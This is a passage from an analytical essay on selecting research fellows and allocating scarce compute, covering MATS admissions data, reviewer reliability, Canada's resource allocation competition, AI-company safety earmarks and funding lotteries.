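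A true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.12. Pooling the three cohorts gives an average of −0.09, with a 95% margin of roughly 0.14 either way, so 0.12 is just outside the plausible range. If the overall impression is less accurate than 0.5, the results make a good coding test even less plausible. The test is probably a weak predictor of mentors' ratings, but it may still have some value, and MATS's conclusion that it "does NOT predict" them goes further than the data.

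Two correlations from cohort 8 fit this reading. The coding score correlated at −0.33 with each of two mentor ratings, one of a fellow's AI safety knowledge and one of their commitment to the mission. These correlations are probably negative because applicants with mediocre coding scores needed unusual knowledge or commitment to get in. Programming skill itself is unlikely to make people care less about AI safety.

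### Predicting ratings and publications from the whole application

A full application might predict mentors' ratings even if a single test does not. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits a statistical model that predicts these ratings from several features at once, including education, background knowledge and the coding score. For cohorts 8 and 9, the features also include reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. The features accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34% in cohort 8 and 26% in cohort 9.

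All three figures are *in-sample*, meaning that MATS tested the model on the same fellows it had used to fit it. With seven to nine features and only 55 to 67 fellows, even random features would appear to explain around 11% to 17% of the variation. A standard adjustment for this lowers cohort 8 to about 25%, cohort 9 to about 13% and cohort 7 to roughly zero. MATS summarises the results as "at most ~25%", which is wrong for two of the three unadjusted figures but may be more accurate than they are.

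Even 13% would be respectable, because it corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 among people MATS had already selected, and the correlation across all applicants could be higher. But a programme couldn't count on that figure, because it has to choose the weights before it knows how anyone will do. No single feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts, so weights fitted to one cohort might do badly in the next.

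MATS also concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that fine ranking among the top fifth is "largely guesswork". The second claim fits the small correlations among fellows. The first may be true, but ratings of fellows can't establish it, because the lowest-scoring applicants never joined the programme and nobody rated them. To find out how such applicants would do, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their scores.

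Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 for predicting whether a fellow went on to publish. These are also in-sample, and some of the samples are small. The highest AUC comes from 21 fellows, of whom 10 had published, and its 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.97. In cohort 9, only 13 of 87 fellows had published, partly because they'd had only about six months to do so.

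The reviewers' score for earlier publications was the strongest predictor in the two later cohorts. MATS treats this as a reason to keep that part of the form. But this result is weak evidence about the value of a place, because people who published before the programme would often have continued to publish without it.

In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that gave applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering, which MATS had no part in designing. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 (95% interval −0.17 to 0.26) between the composite and the results of the 87 people who completed the test. These people had already passed the composite stage and the stream's own first review, which restricted the range of scores so much that the result is weak evidence about the composite's validity.

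The test shows how much of applicants' time late-stage selection can take. If everyone used the full five hours, 87 people spent 435 hours on it. The stream made offers to six, or about 73 hours of applicants' time per offer. Other streams ranked some of the rest, but those applicants had to satisfy those streams' mentors as well.

### What mentors' ratings measure

A low correlation can mean that either the predictor or the outcome measure is poor. Mentors score fellows on four qualities: domain skill, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in the four scores, so fellows who score high on one quality tend to score high on the others.

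A *halo effect* occurs when a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific judgement. MATS interprets its results as a halo effect, although good researchers may just tend to be good at several things. Scores from a second mentor who had worked with the same fellow would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

Mentors may also differ in how generously they rate, and each fellow is usually rated only by mentors who chose to work with them. If half of the variation in ratings reflected differences between mentors, a predictor with a true correlation of 0.3 would show one of only about 0.21, before accounting for any range restriction. Ratings also depend on what mentors need, since a mentor who needs experiments run quickly will value different people from one who wants new theory.

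Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, even though MATS introduced some central review in the last. The analysis infers that changing the selection process is unlikely to raise quality much. But mentors often judge people against others they have recently worked with, so ratings could stay flat even if fellows improved.

### Two student fellowships

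Student groups at Yale and the London School of Economics have made similar checks on their introductory fellowships in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited resources. These fellowships are discussion courses, not research placements, but their organisers also had more applicants than places and relied on scores.

At Yale, interviewers scored applicants on six qualities, and organisers later ranked the fellows by how involved they became in the group. The correlations between the scores and the rankings for four cohorts were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. No cohort had more than 17 fellows, so these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for the second cohort runs from −0.37 to 0.69.

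The organisers pointed out that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed, so range restriction should have been mild. That is true, but if a programme admits 15 of 22 people on a score with a validity of 0.3, the expected correlation among those 15 is still only about 0.21, far too small to detect in a group that size. The organisers then decided to admit everyone above a basic standard and to guarantee any overflow a place in a later term. This was still reasonable, because interviews took a lot of their time, they had found no sign of a benefit, and they had enough volunteers to run more groups.

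The London group rejected about 60% of its applicants. It had too little time for individual interviews, so it put four to six applicants in an online room to discuss an article and work through problems, while an organiser took notes. The total application score explained about 35% of the variation in fellows' overall performance. When the group fitted the weights to the data, the figure rose to 69%, which shows how much fitting to a small sample can raise it.

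Nearly all of the predictive power came from the group interview. Applicants' written evidence of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment did not predict overall performance. This may be partly because the performance measure included how well fellows contributed to discussions, which they had also had to do in the interview. The result fits the personnel research on work samples and structured interviews. For a research fellowship, the nearest equivalent to the group interview would be a short piece of research with feedback from a mentor.

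### How MATS rations mentors

Mentors compete to offer places before applicants are ranked. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS planned for 80 fellows, but the 87 prospective mentors who applied expected to take a total of 223.

Twelve advisers from research groups, AI companies, policy organisations and funders rated the candidates from 1 to 10 and suggested how many fellows each candidate should have. The median candidate had four ratings. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more. It also took some candidates between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly to offset any biases among the advisers. With four ratings, one adviser giving a 6 instead of an 8 lowers the average by half a point, which can take a candidate below 7.

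The choice of mentors affected which research got done. Specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, made up 28% of the candidates but 18% of the accepted mentors. Specialists in oversight and control, which covers ways to supervise AI systems that may not be trustworthy, made up 21% of the candidates and 29% of the accepted mentors. This made competition tighter for fellowship applicants who wanted to work on interpretability before anyone reviewed their applications. Interpretability mentors partly offset this by taking more fellows each, and 23% of fellows ended up in that field.

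MATS staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who in turn choose fellows. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". It lets the programme use expertise that its staff lack, but a blind spot shared by the dozen advisers also affects which fellows are chosen. A reader of MATS's account objected that outsiders could not check the advisers' judgement from summary statistics about them. MATS replied that anonymity encourages honest ratings, as in peer review, but later published the names of ten of the twelve advisers.

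The number of places is limited by a shortage of mentors whom the advisers rate highly and by MATS's capacity to support them. Willing mentors offered nearly three times as much supervision as MATS planned to use, and 115 people applied to mentor in the next round. But some highly rated mentors accepted fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, and the programme finished with 77 fellows, three short of its target. Whether MATS should have accepted more of the lower-rated mentors depends on how accurately the advisers' ratings predict good mentoring, and MATS has not published a test of that.

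### AI-written applications

Written applications used to be informative partly because they took effort. The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a difficult action can reveal ability if able people find it easier. An applicant who understands a research field can write a specific, relevant proposal in an evening, while someone who doesn't might need a week and not bother. With an LLM, either applicant can produce one in minutes.

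Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this effect in applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. They used an LLM to score how closely each application was tailored to the job. Before LLMs became common, employers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring as much as a $26 cut in the bid. Bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who wrote more tailored applications were more likely to complete the job. After LLMs spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it stopped predicting completion.

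Galdin and Silbert estimated the consequences by building a model of the older market and removing written signals from it. In the model, employers then hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These results come from simulating a complete loss of the signal, not from observing who got hired. Part of the effect also comes from price competition, which doesn't occur among fellowship applicants. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when employers chose more on price.

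The loss of information does carry over. In the model, the written signal correlated with ability at 0.55, while everything else employers could see about workers, such as their ratings on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, a correlation of about 0.17. At MATS's selection rate, a fall in validity from 0.55 to 0.17 would cut the gain over a lottery from 1.1σ to about 0.35σ. These figures describe freelance coders, so they only indicate how large the loss might be.

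Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it gave paying members a button that wrote the application for them. The correlation between how well an application was tailored to the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The weakest writers' tailoring improved the most, which made good and bad applicants harder to tell apart. Employers turned instead to workers' track records on the site, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, so the immediate harm may have been small. But newcomers lack an established reputation, and a fellowship that responded by relying on references and past papers would shut out many of the people it exists to train.

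AI-written text is already common in safety applications. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* ran a detection program on the summer 2026 forms and found at least one apparently AI-generated answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). Streams ranked 5.1% of applicants whose main statement of reasoning looked AI-generated, compared with 9.7% of those whose statement looked human-written. Reviewers may have penalised the style, or weaker applicants may have been more likely to use an LLM. Detectors also make mistakes, especially with people who write in a second language and use an LLM only to correct their English.

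Using an LLM to grade applications may help, though the evidence is preliminary. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* (Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 697 applications to a teaching fellowship in Ghana, where about 60% of applicants had used an LLM for their essays. In one group, a human's grade decided who got an in-person assessment; in another, an LLM's grade did; and in the third, the decision rested on the grade of a human who had seen the LLM's. The assessors didn't know which group each applicant came from. Relying on the LLM alone raised the share of applicants eventually hired by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, compared with human grading. Showing humans the LLM's grade made no clear difference, because they often overrode it.

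Human graders at first gave AI-written essays much higher marks, then grew suspicious and halved the gap as they read more. An applicant's mark could thus depend on when a grader read their essay. In the trial, though, anyone who scored above a fixed mark got an assessment, so an LLM that graded more generously could have produced more hires without being better at telling applicants apart. Awuah and colleagues also measured success by assessments and hiring, not by how well people later taught. The trial gives some support to MATS's use of LLM-graded rubrics, but it can't show that the rubrics reward the right things.

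### Accreditation

Many professions deal with uncertainty about people's competence by accrediting them. A medical board examines doctors once, and every hospital can rely on the result. No comparable licence seems to exist for AI safety researchers. Training courses issue certificates of completion, and professional bodies certify people in related fields such as information security, but fellowships generally require neither. MATS told applicants for winter 2026 that it welcomed all backgrounds and levels of experience.

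A shared examination could save a lot of work. Someone who applies to five fellowships now fills in five forms and may take several coding tests, and one recognised result could replace much of that. The examination would be most useful where an incompetent researcher could do real harm, for instance by misusing access to a dangerous model, because selectors there need to know whether someone is good enough.

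Fellowships need to know which applicants are best, or would gain most, and a pass mark discards that information. Suppose half of MATS's 2,203 applicants passed an exam with a validity of 0.3. About 1,100 people would then hold the certificate, for 126 places. Choosing among them at random would gain 0.24σ per place over a lottery of all applicants, while ranking everyone by exam score would gain 0.60σ. If 90% passed, as they did at MATS's first screen, choosing at random among those who passed would gain only 0.06σ. An accrediting body could raise the pass mark until only 126 people passed, but it would then be ranking applicants, and it would have to change the mark every year as the number of applicants and places changed.

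The body would also have to decide what to test applicants on. A standardised programming test would be the easiest to run and defend, but evidence from three cohorts of MATS fellows suggests that it would do little to predict whom mentors will rate highly.

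## Expert review of requests for computing time

A computing centre can grant part of a request, whereas a fellowship can only accept or reject an applicant. Reviewers of computing requests therefore have to judge how much computing time a project needs as well as how good it is. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada asks reviewers to judge both in its yearly Resource Allocation Competition.

### The Canadian competition

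The 2025 competition drew 702 applications. Only faculty members at Canadian institutions can lead an application, so students and independent researchers need a professor to lead theirs. Each new application goes through two reviews. In the technical review, staff check whether the software will run on the chosen machine, whether the code uses it efficiently, and whether the amount requested is reasonable. In the scientific review, a committee of academics in the applicant's field scores the project out of 5. More than 100 academics volunteer on the ten committees.

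The 2025 score covered the project's scientific excellence and feasibility, and whether the team would use the resources well. For 2026, according to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC application guide*, reviewers instead judge feasibility on what a project will do and deliver, "and not on why it is important". Research methods count for 70% of the score and the team's expertise and management for 30%. Importance still matters somewhat, because reviewers consider whether a project is likely to advance its field.

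The change may make scores more consistent, since reviewers can check a plan and a benchmark more easily than they can foresee a discovery. The project's funder may also have judged its importance already, and reviewers do consider whether it has funding. But a careful plan to answer a minor question can now outscore a rougher plan to answer a major one. In AI safety, where researchers disagree strongly about which questions matter, a score that mostly leaves out importance may be a poor measure of the work's value.

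Applicants must ask for at least 25 GPU units, roughly two of Nvidia's H100 chips for a year. The Alliance raised its minimums in 2024, mainly to reduce the number of applications. It fell by 37 that year, to 670, then rose by 32 the next year. Researchers who need less can use whatever capacity is free, but have no guaranteed share.

The yearly cycle is slow. Applications for 2026 closed on November 4, 2025, and the new awards were due to start in early April. SHARCNET, a consortium that runs shared computers in Ontario, gives the next deadline as November 3, 2026, in its *Press Releases*. A professor who thought of an experiment the day after the 2025 deadline would therefore wait about 17 months, until around April 2027, for an award.

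The Alliance had 19,475 GPU units for the 2025 competition and awarded 13,673. It left 30% of its capacity unawarded even though it met only 31% of the demand. It held some of this capacity back deliberately. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *2022 resource allocations competition results* (2022) gives a target of 20% for users without awards, and a similar reserve would explain most of the 2025 gap. The rest may be due to which machines applicants chose. The Alliance awarded slightly more than the full capacity of the Narval cluster and still met only 22% of requests, while on Trillium it awarded 44% of capacity and met 34% of requests.

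### What scaling does to a ranking

The Alliance gives nothing to applications that score 2.0 or lower. The average score in 2025 was 3.9, so the cut-off probably excludes few applicants, and the Alliance rations mostly through the size of awards. The Alliance says that GPU awards depend on the score, the technical justification, evidence of past use, the research area and the size of the group, but its 2025 report gives no formula.

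*2022 CPU Scaling Functions* (2022) describes how the Alliance reduces requests for time on ordinary processors. An applicant whose score beats 85% of the others starts with 85% of the request, and the Alliance then cuts large requests further. In 2021 it made no further cut to requests below 100 core-years (a core-year is one processor core for a year). It applied reduction rates of 24% to requests from 100 to 999 core-years and 38% to larger ones. The largest requests came from 17% of applicants and made up 72% of the time requested.

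Scaling awards by score weakens the score's effect. Suppose every applicant gets a percentage of their request equal to their score's percentile, and high scorers don't ask for more or less time than others. The average score, weighted by the time each applicant receives, is then 1/√π, or about 0.56, standard deviations above the pool's mean. Cutting all awards by the same fraction to fit the supply doesn't change this. At a validity of 0.3, scaling gains 0.17σ per unit of compute over a lottery, half of the 0.34σ that a centre would gain by meeting the top 31% of requests in full.

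Scaling can still be the better policy if the first hours of a project are worth more than the last. Suppose a project's results rise with the square root of its compute. Giving every applicant 31% of their request then produces 56% of what full awards for everyone would produce. If the standard deviation of value is half its mean, full awards to the top 31% of applicants produce about 36% when validity is 0.3 and 40% when it is 0.5.

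The opposite holds for a project that needs one long training run. If nobody can get a result with less than half the request, giving everyone 31% wastes all the compute. So how results depend on the amount of compute can matter more than how accurately reviewers score. A centre could ask applicants what they would do with a third, two-thirds and all of their request, so reviewers could see which projects could still produce results with less.

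One of the Alliance's guiding principles is that, in fairness, all applicants should share the difficulties caused by the shortage. That is a reasonable aim, but partial awards also give applicants a reason to exaggerate how much computing time they need.

### Why scaled awards invite inflated requests

Suppose two groups each need 50 units from a supply of 60, and the centre cuts all requests by the same proportion.

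| Group A asks for | Group B asks for | Share granted | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 60% | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 40% | 20 | 40 |
| 50 | 250 | 20% | 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 30% | 30 | 30 |

B gains 10 units by asking for 100, and A loses 10. If each group's main experiment needs 30 units, both can run it when both make honest requests, but B's exaggeration leaves A with too few. A can defend itself by also asking for 100. Each group then gets 30 units again, but the centre no longer knows what either needs, and a group that returns to an honest request will lose units.

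Scoring the projects doesn't stop applicants from gaining by inflating their requests. Suppose the centre has 60 units of compute, and its scores entitle project A to 75% of its request and project B to 45%. If both honestly request 50 units, A gets 37.5 and B gets 22.5, which uses up the supply. If B instead asks for 100, the entitlements total 82.5 units. After the centre scales them down to fit the supply, A gets about 27 units and B about 33, so the weaker project receives more compute. In effect, the centre is ranking projects by their score multiplied by the size of their request, which can reflect how boldly the applicant asks as much as the value of the work.

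The Canadian reductions for large requests reduce the gain from inflating a request, but they can't remove the incentive. *2022 CPU Scaling Functions* includes as a property of the method that if two applicants have equal scores, the one who asks for more gets more. The table compares pairs of awards, in core-years, from the Alliance's examples.

| Score | Smaller request and award | Larger request and award | Extra award per 100 extra requested |
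|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 225 → 158 | 2,700 → 1,300 | 46 |
| 3.7 | 428 → 204 | 1,900 → 724 | 35 |
| 3.0 | 309 → 115 | 1,900 → 230 | 7 |

These are different projects with rounded scores, so the last column is only a rough guide. It suggests that applicants who expect a high score gain the most from exaggerating.

Canadian applicants tend to request more GPU time than they use, but this doesn't prove that they are deliberately overstating their needs. Someone who has never trained a model on a particular machine can't know how long training will take, and running out of time halfway through is worse than having some left over. Uncertainty and strategy both increase requests, so the totals can't show how much each contributes.

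Technical reviewers can catch a request that is ten times too large, but an applicant can usually defend one that is 50% too large by adding a few more experimental runs. Records of past use are harder to dispute. Reviewers consider whether a group that used little of an earlier award had a good reason, which should discourage exaggeration. But this also gives a group with unused computing time a reason to run jobs of little value before its next application.

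Under the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *RAC Fast Track Application Guide*, a group with an award can renew it for up to two years with a short progress report. The Alliance reuses the old score, and the group can't raise its GPU request. This saves reviewers' time and stops requests from growing, but a group that exaggerated in its first application can keep the benefit for two more years.

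An inflated award doesn't necessarily leave machines idle. Desjardins (2025) explains in *What exactly is a Resource Allocation Competition (RAC) Compute Award?* that the shares of inactive award-holders pass to users without awards. Inflated awards mainly harm honest applicants, who get less priority than they should.

A cap that doesn't depend on the request would remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the example, the centre could announce that each group will get what it asks for or 30 units, whichever is less. B would then gain nothing by asking for 100. If B needed only 20, the cap for A would rise to 40. The economist Yves Sprumont showed in 1991 that under this *uniform rule* nobody can do better by misstating their needs, provided that everyone has an ideal amount and prefers to get as close to it as possible. A centre that trusts its reviewers could give higher caps to groups with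 higher scores, for example 40 units for A and 20 for B, without giving either group a reason to exaggerate.

A laboratory could get round a cap by applying under several names. The Alliance already guards against this by letting each professor lead only one research application at a time and by refusing joint applications from colleagues who aren't working on a common project. A cap also rules out any experiment larger than the cap, so a centre would need a separate competition for very large projects, in which it either grants each request in full or refuses it.

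### Shorter reviews and a cluster for safety research

A light review suits small requests. UKRI makes awards of up to 10,000 GPU-hours on the UK's AI Research Resource. On an H100, that would be about 14 Canadian units, which is below Canada's minimum for peer review. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), launched in January 2024, takes short requests in monthly rounds, so a researcher who misses one round waits only weeks for the next.

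Quick review also makes mistakes less harmful. An applicant whose small request is wrongly refused can improve it and try again the next month. If reviewers wrongly approve one, the centre loses a few weeks of a few GPUs but learns something about how the group uses them, which can inform a later decision on a larger award. A yearly competition offers neither advantage, so it needs more accurate reviewers to do equally well.

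All these programmes serve many fields, so safety projects compete with proposals from other fields. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, instead offered safety researchers free time on its own cluster if it approved their proposals. Its reviewers don't have to compare a study of deceptive AI models with a simulation of galaxies, but they must decide what counts as safety research. Applicants whose work doesn't fit that definition get nothing, however useful the work might be.

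At one point the Center stopped taking applications. When a programme with long-running users does this, it shuts out newcomers however good their projects are, and in effect allocates computing time by order of arrival. Fixed-term awards avoid this because established users have to compete again.

### How far reviewers agree

Every programme that scores proposals depends on its reviewers, and the easiest thing to test is whether they agree. If two panels score the same proposals and their scores are unrelated, the scores mostly reflect each panel's own quirks. If the scores correlate at *r*, a panel's validity (how well its scores correlate with what they are meant to measure) can't normally exceed √*r*.

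Telescope time is probably the closest comparison to computing time, because observatories also ration hours on expensive machines. *Peer Review Under Review* (Patat, 2018) analysed about 15,000 proposals to the European Southern Observatory. When one referee placed a proposal in the top quarter, another referee on the same panel did so about a third of the time, compared with a quarter by chance. Patat estimated this agreement at about 55% for two panels of six referees.

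If scores follow a bell curve, agreement of one-third means that two referees' scores correlate at about 0.2. A standard formula for averaging then gives an expected correlation of 0.2*n*/(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)) between panels of *n* such referees. For six referees this is 0.6, which implies agreement of about 54% on the top quarter, very close to Patat's estimate. The table extends the calculation to other panel sizes. Its last two columns assume that the quality that referees agree on correlates at 0.5 with the value of the work, and that a centre grants 31% of requests in full.

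| Referees per proposal | Correlation between panels | Highest possible validity | Validity if shared judgement tracks value at 0.5 | Gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.25σ |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.37σ |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 0.44σ |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.49σ |

Going from one referee to three adds 0.12σ. Going from six to twelve takes three times as many extra reviews but adds 0.05σ. Beyond a few referees, a centre would gain more from improving its criteria than from adding referees. If all the referees share a mistaken view of what matters, adding more will make the scores more consistent without making them much more valid.

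Reviewers in AI agree about as well as a panel of six astronomers. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, sent a sample of its papers to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers in 2021. Most papers were easy to reject, and committees choosing at random would have disagreed on only about 35%. If the conference ran its review again, about half of the accepted papers would change, much as in 2014. On the bell-curve model, the 2021 result corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56 between committees.

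Differences in how harshly committees mark can also distort scores within a single national competition. Canadian applicants choose which committee reviews them, although the Alliance can move them to another. If the computer science committee marks half a point more harshly than the engineering committee, AI projects it reviews will receive less compute than equally good projects reviewed by the engineering committee. A centre can reduce this error by comparing each score only with others from the same committee, but that assumes all committees receive equally good proposals.

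In the most discouraging study, from biomedical research, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in panels that imitated the real ones, and showed no agreement beyond chance (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*). However, all 25 projects had eventually won funding, so reviewers were trying to tell good proposals from slightly better ones. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that range restriction affects reliability too: when a study includes only the best applications, agreement can appear to vanish even if reviewers agree fairly well across the whole pool. Reviewers may be able to reject weak proposals but not to rank strong ones, which is the main reason some funders draw lots among proposals near the cut-off.

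### Whether scores predict results

Agreement among reviewers limits how valid their scores can be, but it doesn't show that the scores predict anything. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. So the reviewers seem to have seen something in the proposals that was not obvious from a CV.

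In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants from the same data with scores in the top 20%. They concluded that the scores were poor at separating productive projects from unproductive ones. The two findings are compatible because, with so many grants, an average difference can be real but far too small to predict which of two projects will do better.

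Neither result measures how well a funder's scores predict outcomes across all applicants. If scores had a validity of 0.3 in the full pool and the NIH funded exactly the top 20%, the correlation among funded grants would be only about 0.14. Choosing grants by those scores would still gain 0.42 standard deviations per grant over a lottery. Fang and colleagues have good reason to doubt that reviewers can make fine distinctions among the top applications, but their data can't show that reviewers add nothing by rejecting the bottom 80%.

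In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) followed the papers from the 2014 NeurIPS experiment for seven years. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising excellent ones.

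Reviewers may also underrate the most valuable proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, randomly assigned 15 medical research proposals to 142 researchers. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, and so did proposals close to the reviewer's own specialty. If a few unusual projects account for much of a field's value, the bias against novelty could do more harm than ordinary disagreement between reviewers, and averaging scores won't remove it because most reviewers share it.

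All of these studies measure publications or citations, not the value a grant adds. For computing time, a centre could estimate that value better by following applicants just above and below a cut-off, or by comparing projects that received different fractions of similar requests. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada publishes the winners and their awards every year, and its *RAC Annual Reports* page now includes results for 2026. But its list of the information it makes public about winners does not include their scores. If the Alliance gave researchers access to the scores, including those of rejected applicants, they could test whether the scores predict what people do with the computing time.

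### Earmarks inside AI companies

Companies hold the largest stocks of AI compute, and their safety researchers compete for it with product teams and with colleagues training the next model. Executives may favour whichever use brings in revenue soonest. An *earmark* reserves a fixed share of compute for safety, so that safety projects compete only with each other. Someone still has to choose which of those projects get compute.

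The best-known example is from OpenAI, which announced a Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be provided over four years.

That wording committed OpenAI to a fixed amount of compute rather than a share of its future total. If a company has 100,000 GPUs when it makes such a promise, it has to provide 20,000, which would be only 2% of its total if it later had a million. The announcement also spread the compute over four years without a yearly schedule, so OpenAI could postpone most of it without clearly breaking its word.

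Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the team had never come close to receiving the promised 20%, and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. His account relies on unnamed people who knew the team's work, though it fits what Leike said publicly. If it is right, the compute was never reserved in practice, because the team still had to request it case by case.

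In August 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This covers much more than the earlier promise, which was for one team's research. A company could count the computing used to screen users' requests or to train a chatbot to be polite, and reach 20% without running any more experiments on how to control future systems.

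Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) asked for a larger share in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, calling on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A share of a budget is easier to audit than a share of GPUs, but money doesn't guarantee access to machines that a company has already promised to other teams. For an earmark to hold, the company would have to define which work counts, state the share as a fraction of current compute, reserve that fraction in its job-scheduling software, and let an outsider check the usage records.

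## Lotteries, with and without a quality bar

Reviewers seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones, so some funders ask them only to reject the weak ones, then draw lots among the rest. Others rank as usual but draw lots for the last few awards. Both methods give up some of the benefit of ranking, which is worthwhile only if the funder and applicants get enough in return.

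### Four kinds of lottery

In a *full lottery*, every applicant has the same chance. In a *lottery above a bar*, reviewers reject applications below a minimum standard and the funder draws from the rest. In a *lottery among tied scores*, the funder accepts the clear winners and draws lots for the last places among applicants whose scores are too close to separate. In a *weighted lottery*, a higher score improves an applicant's odds but doesn't guarantee selection.

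Suppose MATS had drawn its 126 fellows at random from the top 20% of its 2,203 applicants, or 441 people. Their scores would average 1.40 standard deviations above the pool's mean, compared with 2.01 for the top 126. The gain over a full lottery is ρσ times that average, so drawing from the top 20% keeps 1.40/2.01, or about 70%, of the gain from strict ranking. This share doesn't depend on the ranking's validity, ρ, which cancels out of the fraction. The amount lost does rise with validity, from 0.06σ per place at a validity of 0.1 to 0.30σ at 0.5.

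The last column of the table gives the approximate chance that the applicant whose work would be most valuable gets a place, again at a validity of 0.3.

| Rule | People in the draw | Share of ranking's gain kept | Gain at ρ = 0.3 | Best applicant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | None | 100% | 0.60σ | 28% |
| Draw from the top 10% | 220 | 88% | 0.53σ | 23% |
| Accept the top 2%, draw from the next 18% | 397 | 84% | 0.50σ | 23% |
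| Draw from the top 20% | 441 | 70% | 0.42σ | 17% |
| Draw from the top 50% | 1,102 | 40% | 0.24σ | 10% |
| Odds proportional to percentile | 2,203 | 28% | 0.17σ | 9% |
| Full lottery | 2,203 | 0% | 0 | 6% |

A lottery above a bar looks better when some applicants cheat. The 44 people who faked top scores in the earlier example would take about 13 places in a draw from the top 20%, compared with 44 under strict ranking. If their work is worth one standard deviation (σ) less than everyone else's, the draw gains about 0.29σ per place, while strict ranking gains less than 0.1σ.

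### Deciding which scores are tied

A proposal with an average score of 4.6 may not be better than one with 4.5, since one strict reviewer could account for the difference. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main research funder, has a statistical method for deciding when such a difference is too small to rely on. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the method, which treats each score as the sum of the overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's strictness and random error. It then uses all the scores to estimate the probability that any one proposal is better than any other.

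These probabilities give each proposal an *expected rank*, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is at least as good as it. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being better than B and a 90% chance of being better than C, and B has an 85% chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, B's is 1.75 and C's is 2.75. A and B are nearly tied, and C is clearly behind.

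The method then calculates a 50% credible interval for each proposal's rank, a range that has an even chance of containing the true rank if the model is right. The funder draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford. It funds proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those entirely below, and draws lots among those whose intervals cross it.

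Heyard and colleagues tried this on scores from a February 2020 fellowship competition. Three of the five panels would have needed no lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have drawn two winners from four proposals, so chance would have decided 4 of the 32 fellowships. The number is small partly because Heyard and colleagues chose a narrow 50% interval, which keeps the lottery groups small. They describe this as a political choice, made because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval would put many more proposals into the draw.

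A deeper objection is that a funder who fully trusts such a model never needs a lottery to get the best expected result, as Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might make, so at least one of those selections must be as good as the lottery. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a lottery, and the funder needs another reason, such as fairness, lower costs or doubts about the model.

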